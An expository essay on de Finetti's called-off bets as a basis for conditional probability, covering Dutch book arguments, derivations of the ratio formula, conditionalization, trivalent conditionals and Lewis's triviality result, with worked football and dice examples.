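# Called-off bets: de Finetti's conditional wagers as a foundation of conditional probability

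## What a called-off bet is and how to price one

A called-off bet is a bet on one event, A, that stands only if a second event, B, happens. If B doesn't happen, the seller returns the buyer's money. Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), an Italian mathematician who held that a probability is always some person's degree of belief, used such bets to define conditional probability, the probability of A given B, written P(A|B). He defined it as the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the called-off bet. Textbooks usually define P(A|B) as the ratio of P(A and B) to P(B), which de Finetti derived as a theorem from his definition.

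De Finetti's own example comes from lectures he gave at the University of Trieste in 1932. Two people bet on a football match and agree that a draw makes the bet void. In the lecture manuscript, which Baratgin (2021) translates in *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, de Finetti says they are betting that, if either side wins, "the victory will go to team A". A draw makes that statement neither true nor false.

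Let the condition B be "no draw", and let A be "team A wins". The buyer pays a price q for a ticket that pays a stake of 1 if it wins.

| Result | Ticket returns | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (team A wins) | 1 | 1 − q |
| B without A (the other team wins) | 0 | −q |
| Not B (a draw) | q | 0 |

The seller's gains are the same numbers with the signs reversed. The buyer's gain in the bottom row is 0 because the seller refunds the price q. If the ticket returned nothing after a draw, the buyer would lose q. *Handout for Phil 4300*, a university teaching text, defines the same bet in terms of odds. At odds of 3:2 and a stake of $10, the buyer risks $6 to gain $4, and gets the $6 back if the condition fails.

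### Fair prices and the Dutch book

De Finetti bases what the buyer should pay on the idea of a fair price, which is easiest to see in an ordinary bet with no condition. In *On the Probability Concept*, de Finetti (1933) imagines a person who values at 30 lire a bet that returns 100 lire if some event occurs. The person's "betting ratio" is 0.30, and he must be willing to take either side of a bet at that ratio. He will pay 3, 30 or 300 lire for a promise of 10, 100 or 1,000 lire if the event occurs, and he will make the same promises to anyone who pays him those sums.

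The price is informative because the person must be willing to take either side of the bet. A shopkeeper, who only sells, adds a margin, but someone who might end up as buyer or seller has no reason to add one, since it would count against him if he were the buyer. With the stake at 1, the fair price is a number between 0 and 1, which de Finetti took to be the person's degree of belief. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same point with tickets in *Subjective Probability* (Jeffrey 2004). In his example, someone who thinks one dollar is the right price for a ticket worth ten dollars if there was once life on Mars gives past life on Mars a probability of 0.1.

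Fair prices can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose someone's fair price is 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if team A wins, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if team A does not win. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for 1.05. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bookmaker pays out 1 and keeps 0.05 whatever the result. If the second price is 0.50 instead, the bookmaker buys both tickets for 0.95, collects 1, and again gains 0.05. Only a second price of 0.55, which makes the prices sum to 1, prevents a guaranteed profit.

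A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each at a price the person calls fair, that together lose that person money however things turn out. A person is coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against their fair prices. De Finetti's example is a contest that can end in a win, a draw or a loss. If the person's ratios for the three results are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, a competitor can buy bets on all three for 90 lire and be certain to receive 100. If the ratios are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the competitor can sell the three bets for 110 lire and be certain to pay out only 100.

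Coherence only requires a person's prices to be consistent with one another. Prices of 0.45 on a team winning and 0.55 on it not winning are coherent, but so are 0.99 and 0.01, even if the team has not won all season. De Finetti treated the consistency of the prices as a mathematical problem and the motives behind them as a psychological one.

Incoherence by itself does not cost anyone money either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give that person a sure gain. Jeffrey better interprets the sure loss as a way of dramatizing an inconsistency. The person in the example values the two tickets together at 1.05, although holding both is the same as holding a guaranteed 1. The person therefore gives the same goods two different values, depending on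 how they are described.

The method also assumes that the value of money is proportional to the amount, so that a gain of 2 is worth twice a gain of 1. This is roughly true only when the stakes are neither too large nor too small. People fear losing large sums, which is why de Finetti was content to cap the stakes. For small sums, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who sketched his own Dutch book argument in 1926, noticed people's "reluctance to bother with trifles".

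### Three tickets on one match

A bettor gives "no draw" a probability of 0.75 and "team A wins" a probability of 0.45, which leaves 0.25 for a draw and 0.30 for a win by the other team. A bet on team A "if there is a winner" could be any of three tickets, which are worth different amounts.

| Result | Probability | "No draw and A wins" returns | "A draw, or A wins" returns | Called-off bet, bought at 0.60, returns |
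|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A wins | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other team wins | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| **Fair price** | | **0.45** | **0.70** | **0.60** |

The tickets differ only in what happens if the match is a draw. The ticket on "no draw and A wins" loses after a draw. Since a win rules out a draw, this is just a bet on team A, and its fair price is 0.45. The ticket on "a draw, or A wins" pays in full after a draw. It is a bet on what logicians call the material conditional, which treats "if B, then A" as "not B, or A" and so counts it as true whenever B is false. Its fair price is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70.

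The called-off bet returns the price after a draw, and its fair price is 0.60. At that price, the buyer gains 0.40 with probability 0.45, which adds 0.18 to the expected gain, and loses 0.60 with probability 0.30, which subtracts 0.18. A draw contributes nothing. The expected gain is therefore zero, so neither side has an advantage.

At any other price q, the expected gain is 0.45(1 − q) − 0.30q, or 0.45 − 0.75q. A buyer who confused the called-off bet with the first ticket and paid 0.45 would expect to gain about 0.11. A buyer who confused it with the second and paid 0.70 would expect to lose 0.075. This calculation takes the bettor's probabilities as given and uses expected gain as the test of fairness. De Finetti proved the stronger result that any price other than 0.60 would leave this bettor open to a Dutch book.

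De Finetti told his students in the Trieste lectures that the material conditional amounts to the claim that the conditional statement is not false. In betting terms, its probability, 0.70, is the probability that the buyer does not lose the called-off bet. The probability that the buyer wins it is 0.45. The fair price of 0.60 is the share of wins among the cases in which the bet stands, 0.45 out of 0.75.

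The prices spread further apart as the condition becomes less likely. Suppose two very defensive teams draw with probability 0.90, team A wins with probability 0.06, and the other team wins with probability 0.04. The called-off bet is still worth 0.60, but the ticket on "no draw and A wins" falls to 0.06 and the ticket on "a draw, or A wins" rises to 0.96. The probability of a draw accounts for 0.90 of that last price, so reading it as confidence in team A greatly overstates the team's chances. If a draw were impossible, all three tickets would have the same price.

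### Writing the bet down

A price of 0.60 measures a conditional probability only if the wording of the bet assigns every possible result to the correct row of the payoff table. Both parties must be able to tell whether B happened, from an agreed source and by an agreed date. The condition "no draw", for example, is ambiguous if a cup match stands at 1–1 after ninety minutes and team A wins on penalties.

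De Finetti made a similar argument against theorists who defined probability as the limit of a frequency over infinitely many trials. We can count how often a roulette ball lands on black in a thousand spins, but we can't observe the limit, so a bet on it could never pay out.

The wording of A needs the same care, but only for the cases in which B happens. De Finetti pointed out that "if one of the two teams wins, team A does not lose" is the same bet as "if one of the two teams wins, team A wins". The two phrases differ only if the match is a draw, and a draw calls off the bet. Without the condition they would be different bets, worth 0.70 and 0.45 in the example.

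The contract should also state the refund rule. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* also uses, the buyer gets back the purchase price. The refund must be the full price for the bet's fair price to equal P(A|B). If the seller keeps a fee of 0.06 from every refund, the buyer loses that amount on a draw, and the price at which the expected gain is zero drops from 0.60, which is P(A|B), to 0.58, even though nobody's opinion of team A has changed.

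Delay has a similar effect. The seller holds the buyer's money until the match is over, and money now is often worth more than the same amount later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Darrell Rowbottom with the general point that this lag can make buying a bet and selling it worth different amounts to the same person. The difference is negligible for a match on Saturday, but not for a condition that may take ten years to fail.

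A condition that fails is different from one that is never settled. A draw makes the football bet void, and the buyer can ask for the money back. A match that stops at half-time because the floodlights fail has neither a winner nor a draw, and the parties will be left arguing over the money if their contract does not mention such matches. Jeffrey raises the same problem for his ticket on Mars. Even if there was life on Mars, the ticket is probably not worth ten dollars to him, because he cannot cash it if nobody discovers the truth in his lifetime.

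The usual remedy is to set a deadline and refund any bet still unsettled by then. This is sensible, but it changes the condition from "no draw" to "the match finishes, and not in a draw". The change is harmless if the reasons for abandoning a match have nothing to do with who is winning. But suppose team A's supporters invade the pitch when their side is behind, so that 0.05 of the 0.30 probability of a defeat becomes the probability of an abandoned match. The buyer now gets a refund on some bets that would have lost. The fair price rises to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, and a reader who took it for the probability of a win given no draw would overrate team A.

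### From the 1928 coin to the Paris text

Scholars have commonly dated de Finetti's theory of conditional events to a congress in Paris in 1935. Baratgin found an earlier version among de Finetti's papers at the University of Pittsburgh, in seven typed pages dated 16 September 1928. Their title translates as "The subordinate event as a logical entity". Italian and French mathematicians at the time usually used "subordinate" to mean "conditional".

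In the manuscript's example, someone bets that "if I throw a coin, it will show head", and then does not throw it. The sentence is true as a material conditional because its "if" part is false, but de Finetti wrote that the bettor "could not claim to have won the bet". Baratgin knows of no earlier written record in which de Finetti presents a conditional bet. Later in the manuscript, de Finetti assigns +1, 0 and −1 to a conditional event that is true, void or false, respectively. These are the buyer's gains on a called-off bet with a stake of 2 and a price of 1.

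In a 1931 paper, de Finetti explained why he wanted to define conditional probability through a bet. He conceded that one could define P(A|B) as P(A and B) divided by P(B), but then the multiplication rule, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A|B), would be only "a concealed definition" of the symbol P(A|B). He promised instead "a direct psychological definition" from which the rule would follow by coherence alone. He introduced the football match example the following year, in his Trieste lectures.

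De Finetti (1937) kept the promise in *La prévision*, the published text of his lectures at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris. As in the football bet, the buyer wins if A and B both happen, loses if B happens without A, and has the bet called off if B doesn't happen. De Finetti considered this bet together with ordinary bets on the events themselves, wrote out the gain in each case, and derived the ratio formula from the requirement that no choice of stakes should guarantee a loss.

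## Proving the ratio formula with bets, and where the proof stops

De Finetti's promise to derive the ratio formula from coherence matters because no one could violate the formula if it were a definition. If P(A|B) means P(A and B) divided by P(B), a person who sets P(A and B) at 0.45 and P(B) at 0.75 has already set P(A|B) at 0.60. If it means the price of a called-off bet, the person sets all three prices separately, and one may not fit the others.

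### Two proofs

The shorter proof builds the called-off bet out of two ordinary tickets. One pays 1 if A and B both happen. The other pays q, the price of the called-off bet, if B doesn't happen.

| Result | Ticket on "A and B" returns | Ticket on "not B" returns | Both tickets return | Called-off bet returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B without A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not B | 0 | q | q | q |

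The last two columns are identical. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, write the called-off bet as exactly this sum. The fair price of the first ticket is P(A and B). The second ticket has a stake of q, so its fair price is q(1 − P(B)). If the two tickets together are worth what the called-off bet is worth, then

q = P(A and B) + q(1 − P(B)).

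Subtracting q(1 − P(B)) from both sides leaves q × P(B) = P(A and B), and dividing by P(B) gives the ratio formula. In the football example, the two tickets cost 0.45 and 0.15, for a total of 0.60.

De Finetti's 1937 proof, which Baratgin sets out in modern notation, is longer. He begins with the case in which A cannot happen without B, just as team A cannot win a drawn match. An opponent may bet on A at price p₁ with stake S₁, on B at price p₂ with stake S₂, and on A given B at price p with stake S. A negative stake means that the opponent sells the bet instead of buying it. The opponent's gain in each outcome is:

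- A happens: (1 − p)S + (1 − p₁)S₁ + (1 − p₂)S₂
- B happens without A: −pS − p₁S₁ + (1 − p₂)S₂
- B doesn't happen: −p₁S₁ − p₂S₂

These are three linear equations in three stakes, and their determinant depends only on the prices. If it is not zero, the opponent can pick any three gains, such as 1 in every outcome, and solve for the stakes that produce them. Coherence therefore requires the determinant, p₁ − p × p₂, to be zero, so the price of A must equal the price of A given B times the price of B.

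If A can happen without B, de Finetti replaces A with "A and B". This works because called-off bets on the two pay the same whenever B happens. Bayes' rule then follows, because P(A|B) × P(B) and P(B|A) × P(A) both equal P(A and B).

De Finetti added that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. In the football example, the opponent's three gains average zero for every choice of stakes when weighted by the probabilities of the three results (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25), so the opponent can't be ahead in all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved in 1955 the general result that nobody can make a Dutch book out of finitely many bets against prices that obey the probability axioms. Without such a result, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey the axioms, since obeying them might not remove it.

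### What a wrong price costs

Suppose a bettor prices "team A wins" at 0.45 and "no draw" at 0.75, but prices the called-off bet at 0.50 instead of 0.60. An opponent makes three trades with this bettor, each at the bettor's own price:

1. The opponent buys the called-off bet for 0.50.
2. The opponent sells the bettor a 1-unit bet on "team A wins" for 0.45.
3. The opponent buys a bet on "no draw" with a stake of 0.50, for 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375.

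| Result | Gain on the called-off bet | Gain on "team A wins" | Gain on "no draw" | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A wins | +0.50 | −0.55 | +0.125 | **+0.075** |
| Other team wins | −0.50 | +0.45 | +0.125 | **+0.075** |
| Draw | 0 | +0.45 | −0.375 | **+0.075** |

The bettor loses 0.075 to the opponent whatever happens. This is also the value of de Finetti's determinant at these prices, 0.45 − 0.50 × 0.75. If the bettor's price is too high, the opponent reverses the trades. A bettor who prices the called-off bet at 0.70, perhaps after confusing it with the material conditional, loses 0.70 × 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.075.

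The guaranteed gain equals the error in the price multiplied by P(B), here 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075. The same error yields a gain of only 0.01 in the match between defensive teams, where the probability of a winner is 0.10. An incoherent conditional price therefore guarantees only a small loss when the condition is unlikely.

### Whether a package is worth the sum of its parts

Both proofs assume that someone who finds each of several bets fair also finds them fair together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus home. He might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but refuse to take both and risk having to walk.

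The football tickets can raise the same difficulty. With a stake of $10, the ticket on "no draw and A wins" costs $4.50 and the ticket that supplies the refund costs $1.50. Someone with $7 who needs $2 for the bus can afford either ticket but not both. This person would also turn down the called-off bet at $6, more because of the bus fare than because of their opinion of team A.

One reply states the payoffs in utility, a measure of how much the person values each result, so that the figures already include the walk home. But then the utilities of separate bets have to add up, which is the same assumption in other units. David Christensen instead restricts the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value it in proportion to its amount. For them the sum is correct. He then argued that since incoherent beliefs are defective in simple agents, they must be defective in everyone.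 The Encyclopedia objects that the simple agent's loss comes from the beliefs and the preferences together, so it doesn't show that the beliefs alone are at fault. That seems right, but the restricted claim is enough for reading a probability off a price, provided the stakes are small enough that the outcome of one bet doesn't change what the next is worth.

De Finetti also had a test that needs no opponent. The person states a number for each event and incurs a penalty equal to the squared difference between that number and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A called-off forecast carries no penalty. The numbers are incoherent if some other set would never give a larger total penalty and would sometimes give a smaller one. The bettor's 0.50, 0.45 and 0.75 fail this test. Replacing them with 0.54, 0.41 and 0.77 lowers the total penalty from 0.615 to about 0.613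 if team A wins, from 0.515 to about 0.513 if the other team wins, and from 0.765 to 0.761 after a draw. Gilio and Sanfilippo show that the same prices pass both the penalty test and the betting test. Like the betting test, however, the penalty test adds up results across forecasts.

### Conditions with probability zero

If P(B) = 0, then P(A and B) is also 0 and the replication equation reduces to q = q. Any price satisfies it, whether 0.2 or 5. De Finetti's determinant is also zero whatever the price of the called-off bet.

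An event with probability zero may still be possible. The philosopher Alan Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which someone picks a point at random on a perfect sphere. The equator has no area, so the probability that the point lies on it is 0. Yet the probability that the point is in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator, is surely 1/2. The ratio formula doesn't give this answer, because it requires dividing 0 by 0, which is undefined.

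Gilio and Sanfilippo use a stricter test of coherence, which ignores every outcome in which all the bets are off. For a single called-off bet, that leaves only the outcomes in which B happens. In those outcomes, someone who buys at 5 loses either 4 or 5, so the price is incoherent, however unlikely B is. Under this test, q must be in the range from 0 to 1, and it must be 1 if B guarantees A and 0 if B rules A out.

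The test has to cover every subset of the bets as well as the whole set. Suppose someone pays 0.50 for a bet on "team A wins" that stands only if the match is a draw. This bet can't win. The same person pays 1 for a bet on "team A wins" that stands only if there is no draw. If team A wins, the first bet is off and the second returns what it cost, so the total gain is zero at any stakes. No choice of stakes therefore makes the gain positive in every outcome or negative in every outcome, and the pair passes. Tested alone, the first bet fails because its buyer loses 0.50 whenever it stands.

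The 1/2 in Borel's example comes from a judgment that the two halves of the equator are alike. Even the stricter test requires only that the prices for west and east add up to 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 do that as well.

How much this gap in the proof matters depends on whether anyone ever learns that a condition with probability zero holds. Rescorla argues in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* that it matters a great deal in science. Each exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a location or a mass, normally has probability zero, and researchers in statistics and robotics routinely condition on exact values. He grants that this is an idealization, since real instruments have a margin of error and the resulting interval has positive probability. Two people settling a bet have only real instruments, so they could never establish that the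 point was exactly on the equator. The gap is mostly theoretical for bets of that kind, but it has practical consequences for someone who gives probability zero to an event that then happens in plain view.

### A constraint on conditional probability, or an analysis of it

Hájek has a more general complaint about textbooks that define conditional probability as a ratio. Suppose you believe a coin is fair. The probability that it lands heads, given that Hájek tosses it fairly, is 1/2. To get this from the ratio, you would need a probability that he tosses it fairly, and he has told you nothing about that. If you have no opinion on the matter, the ratio has no numerator or denominator, but the conditional probability is still 1/2.

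A vague opinion causes the same trouble. Someone might be able to say only that a party's chance of winning the next election is between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet the probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that the party wins, is exactly 1/2.

Defenders of the ratio formula can answer that we sometimes know a ratio without knowing its terms. If two children balance on a seesaw, their weights are in the ratio of 1 to 1, whatever they weigh. Hájek replies that the children do have weights, whereas a probability you never formed has no hidden value to discover. Defenders can also argue that every exact value you might fill in for the toss would give 1/2. Hájek accepts this, but points out that "the same ratio under every admissible way of filling in the gaps" is a different and longer analysis, and that it needs conditional probabilities to determine which ways are admissible.

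He concludes that the ratio is a constraint on conditional probability. If P(A and B) and P(B) both have exact values and P(B) is above zero, P(A|B) must equal their ratio. Otherwise, the formula places no constraint on P(A|B). The bets prove no more than this. Suppose a person quotes 0.50 for a bet on heads that is called off if the coin isn't tossed, but declines to quote a price for a bet that the toss will happen. An opponent then lacks the other bets needed for a Dutch book. If the person later prices the bet on the toss at 0.30, the price of a bet on "toss and heads" has to be 0.15.

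Hájek's criticism therefore does not refute de Finetti's theorem, and it supports de Finetti's decision not to start from the ratio. Hájek names de Finetti among the earlier writers who treated conditional probability as basic, and quotes his later remark that "every evaluation of probability, is conditional" on what the person knows at the time.

### A price now and a belief later

A called-off bet is priced before anyone knows whether B will happen, and neither proof covers what the person will think after learning B. Conditionalization, the rule that the new probability of A should equal the old P(A|B), therefore needs its own argument. Paul Teller published one in 1973 and credited it to the philosopher David Lewis.

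Suppose the bettor now has the coherent prices of 0.45, 0.75 and 0.60. After the match the bettor will first hear only whether it was a draw, and plans to price team A at 0.50 on hearing that it was not. A bookmaker who knows the plan can proceed as follows:

1. Before the match, the bookmaker sells the bettor the two tickets that make up the called-off bet, for 0.45 and 0.15.
2. The bookmaker also sells a ticket that pays 0.10 if there is no draw, for 0.075. The bettor has now paid 0.675.
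3. After a draw, the refund ticket pays 0.60 and the others pay nothing.
4. If there is no draw, the third ticket pays 0.10, and the bookmaker buys a 1-unit bet on team A from the bettor for 0.50. If team A has won, the first ticket pays the bettor the 1 that the bettor owes on this bet.

The bettor gets back 0.60 in every case and loses 0.075. The bookmaker has sold the called-off bet at 0.60 and arranged to buy it back at 0.50. The third ticket spreads the profit so that the bookmaker also earns it in a draw.

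Unlike the earlier proofs, this argument requires the bettor to settle on the deviant plan in advance and then follow it, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Bas van Fraassen. If the bettor has no plan and simply thinks again on hearing the news, the bookmaker can't know before the match which side to take. The argument therefore counts against planning to depart from one's conditional prices, but it doesn't show that everyone must have a plan.

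The possible pieces of news must also form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will arrive. Rescorla notes that Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book over time against a coherent person who conditionalizes, provided every member of the partition has positive probability. Dmitri Gallow showed that if the possible pieces of news overlap, a bookmaker can sometimes exploit people who conditionalize, because learning either of two overlapping propositions raises their probability that both are true, and the bookmaker can predict the rise.

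The news must also be everything the person learns. The Monty Hall game shows how easily this condition can fail. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and the player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors, never the one with the car. If the car is behind door 1, he chooses between doors 2 and 3 at random.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Probability |
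|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

A bet on door 1 that is refunded if the car is behind door 3 has a fair price of 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. Suppose the host then opens door 3 and there is no car. The bet stands, but the probability that the car is behind door 1 is 1/3, not 1/2. The player has learned that the host opened door 3, as well as that the car isn't there. The host was certain to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, but had only a 1/2 chance of opening it if the car was behind door 1. The called-off bet that matches what the player learned is refunded if the host opens door 2, and its fair price is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

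A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from a player who raises the probability of door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens. Before the host acts, the bookmaker buys a 1-unit bet on door 1 from the player for 1/3. Afterwards the bookmaker sells the bet back for 1/2, so the player loses 1/6 wherever the prize is. Catonini and Lanzani prove in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* that avoiding this kind of sure loss requires the earlier probabilities to be a weighted average of the possible later ones, which fails here because any weighted average of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/2.

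The sure loss disappears if nobody asks for a price until the host has opened a door, but the mistake can still be expensive. Catonini and Lanzani describe a weaker Dutch book, in which players lose money on average wherever the car is. Suppose many players each receive one of the three doors at random, and each believes, once the host has opened another, that the two remaining doors are equally likely. A bookmaker offers every player a bet that gains 1.10 if the car is behind the player's own door and loses 1 if it isn't. Each player expects to gain 0.05. But wherever the car is, only about a third of the players hold the right door, and the players lose 0.30 each on average. Each player's prices for the two remaining doors add up to 1, so checking those prices alone would not reveal the error, which lies in the player's model of how the host chooses.

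## Reading an "if" sentence as a called-off bet

"If unemployment rises next year, crime will rise too" is an indicative conditional, an ordinary "if B, then A" sentence about what is or will be the case. How confident you should be in it depends on what you would pay for the matching called-off bet, a bet that crime will rise, called off if unemployment doesn't. If your fair price is 0.80, you should be 80% confident in the sentence. Politzer, Over and Baratgin (2010), in *Betting on conditionals*, use this example to show how easily people in an argument slip from asserting such a sentence to betting on it, just by putting "I bet that" in front.

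Ramsey proposed a similar test without money. Two people who disagree about "if B, then A" should add B hypothetically to what they know, then argue about A. The refund has the same effect as Ramsey's supposition, because a buyer who gets the money back when B fails has no reason to think about those cases.

### True, false or void

De Finetti gave the sentence three possible values, one for each result of the bet.

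| What happens | Called-off bet | De Finetti's "if B, then A" | Material conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | won | true | true |
| B without A | lost | false | false |
| Not B | refunded | void | true |

The two readings differ only in the bottom row, but that row had most of the probability in the match between defensive teams. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2024) uses another example, from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Someone who is 90% sure that it is eight o'clock must be at least 90% sure that it is eight or eleven, but that gives them no reason to be 90% sure that if it isn't eight, it is eleven.

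The American philosopher Ernest Adams held that "if B, then A" is acceptable to the degree that P(A|B) is high, a claim now known as Adams' thesis. It follows from the betting test, since P(A|B) is the fair price of the bet. As a description of how people talk, it has good experimental support when B is relevant to A and weaker support when B is irrelevant.

In de Finetti's table, "If Mary is in Paris, she is in France" is void when Mary is in Berlin, which is awkward because most people would call it true. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2020), in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals Part I*, reply that "true" here means that the sentence deserves full confidence. The corresponding bet is worth 1 wherever Mary is. This seems right, but it means people sometimes use "true" for the price of a bet and sometimes for its result.

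### Lewis's triviality argument

In 1976 David Lewis published a proof that Adams' thesis conflicts with treating conditionals as ordinary propositions. A fair die shows how it works. "If it lands even, it is a six" should have probability 1/3, because one of the three even faces is a six. Suppose that this sentence is true or false on every roll, including the odd ones. Lewis's reasoning then goes as follows:

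1. By the law of total probability, the probability of the sentence is P(six) × P(sentence given six) + P(not six) × P(sentence given not six).
2. Suppose you learn that the die landed on six. The probability of a six given an even number is now 1, so by Adams' thesis the sentence has probability 1.
3. Suppose you learn instead that it did not land on six. The probability of a six given an even number is now 0, so the sentence has probability 0.
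4. The probability of the sentence is therefore 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6.

This is the probability of a six, so adding "if it lands even" has made no difference. The same steps would make the probability of any "if B, then A" equal to P(A), provided B is compatible with both A and not-A. Lewis concluded that Adams' thesis cannot hold in general for conditionals that are either true or false in every case.

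On de Finetti's table, the sentence is true on a six, false on a two or a four, and void on an odd roll. Its probability is P(true) divided by P(true or false), which is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2023), in *Trivalent Conditionals*, derive this formula from fair betting odds. A bettor who stakes 1 on the sentence gets it back on an odd roll. The bet is fair if a win returns 3, because the expected return is then 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 1/2 = 1, the same as the stake. A threefold return corresponds to a probability of 1/3.

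Égré and colleagues reject step 1. The weights of 1/6 and 5/6 are correct for all rolls, but the sentence is void for half of them. Among the even rolls, a six has a weight of 1/3 and the other two faces together have 2/3, which gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. The law of total probability still holds for sentences that contain no "if".

Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals*, keep step 1 and block the argument later. They give a void conditional its own fair price as its numerical value, which here is 1/3. If the die did not land on six, five faces remain. The sentence has the value 0 on two of them and 1/3 on the other three, for an average of 1/5. Step 3 therefore fails, and the sum in step 4 becomes 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/3. (In other examples step 2 fails as well. It survives here because a six is always even.)

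The values 1/5 and 0 belong to tickets bought at different times. Someone who bought the bet for 1/3 before the roll, and then hears that the roll was not a six, still has a 3/5 chance of a refund of 1/3, so the old ticket is worth 1/5. A new ticket is worth nothing, because it can't win and would refund only what the buyer pays for it now. On this diagnosis, Lewis used the price of a new ticket where the calculation required the value of the old one.

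### Joining and nesting conditionals

De Finetti's rule for "and" makes a joint sentence true if both halves are true, false if either is false, and void otherwise. This gives a bad result for an example from Égré and colleagues, the prediction that John will go to the beach if tomorrow is sunny and to the museum if it isn't. One half is always void, so the whole can never be true, even if the sun shines and John spends the day at the beach. Unless John is certain to do as predicted, the prediction's probability is 0.

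Égré, Rossi and Sprenger prefer the tables that William Cooper published in 1968. In Cooper's table for "and", if one half of the sentence is void, the whole sentence takes the value of the other half. Égré and colleagues justify this by the betting analogy, since someone who wins one bet and gets a refund on another has won overall.

The two repairs (Cooper's tables, and Gilio and Sanfilippo's use of the price as a value) give different answers for the sentence "if the die landed even, it was a two; and if it landed odd, it was a one".

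| Die lands on | "If even, a two" | "If odd, a one" | De Finetti's "and" | Cooper's "and" | "And" with void valued at its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | void | true | void | true | 1/3 |
| 2 | true | void | void | true | 1/3 |
| 3 or 5 | void | false | false | false | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | false | void | false | false | 0 |
| **Probability or price** | **1/3** | **1/3** | **0** | **1/3** | **1/9** |

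Cooper's answer is the chance that whichever prediction applies turns out right. Égré and colleagues cite experiments by Santorio and Wellwood that support it. They also prove that, under Cooper's tables, any compound of conditionals is equivalent to one simple conditional, so a single called-off bet can always replace a bet on the compound. In this example, the replacement is an ordinary bet on "a one or a two".

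The drawback of this convenience is that a sentence joined by "and" can be more probable than one of its parts. Under Cooper's tables, "It landed odd, and if it landed even, it was a six" has probability 1/2, but its second half has a probability of only 1/3. This is because a bet on the whole sentence wins if the roll is odd, even though a bet on the second half is called off.

Gilio and Sanfilippo avoid this. They checked four three-valued versions of "and", including de Finetti's and Cooper's, and found that none kept all the basic rules that hold for ordinary events. In their own version, the joint sentence is worth 1 if both halves are true and 0 if either is false. If one half is true and the other void, it is worth the price of the void half. The price of the joint sentence never exceeds the price of either half. For the odd-or-six sentence, that price is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

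Égré and colleagues object to using P(A|B) as a value because the probability of a sentence should depend on when it is true, not the other way round. Sanfilippo and colleagues answer that this is not circular, since the bettor names a price first and the refund is then a fixed sum. That answer is good for a bet but less convincing for a sentence, because two people with different prices would give different values to the same void sentence.

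#### What happens to modus ponens

Cooper also changed the truth table for "if". De Finetti treated a void condition like a false one, and Cooper treated it like a true one. The difference matters only when the condition can itself be void, as in "If the match is off when it rains, then it is off when it snows", an example that Sanfilippo and colleagues discuss. If it snows without raining and the match goes ahead, "the match is off when it rains" is void and "it is off when it snows" is false. The whole sentence is then void under de Finetti's table and false under Cooper's.

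Modus ponens lets us infer A from B and "if B, then A". In the snow example, de Finetti's table makes both premises void and the conclusion false. Modus ponens therefore fails if a valid argument can never have a false conclusion without a false premise. Cooper's table makes the long conditional false, so one premise is false and the example is not a counterexample.

If we keep de Finetti's table and require only that valid arguments preserve truth, modus ponens is valid, but so is the inference from "if it is a six, it is even" to "if it is even, it is a six", because both sentences are true only when the roll is a six. Égré and colleagues show that with de Finetti's "if", each of the five standard definitions of validity either makes modus ponens invalid, makes "if A, then A" invalid, or lets a conditional imply its converse.

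Cooper's repair fully restores modus ponens only when its premises are certain. The philosopher Vann McGee gave a famous counterexample with uncertain premises, based on the 1980 US presidential election. Ronald Reagan was the favourite, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was far behind. Suppose their chances of winning were 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. "If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" is certain, and "A Republican will win" has probability 0.91. Yet "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" has a probability of only 0.01/0.10 = 0.10.

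Read as bets, the premise and the conclusion have different conditions. The bet on the long conditional stands only if a Republican other than Reagan wins, so Anderson must have won. The bet in the conclusion also stands if Carter wins. Égré and colleagues accept that modus ponens fails here, and the example suggests they are right. With simple conditionals, the drop in probability from premises to conclusion is limited. If both premises have a probability of at least 0.9, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.81.

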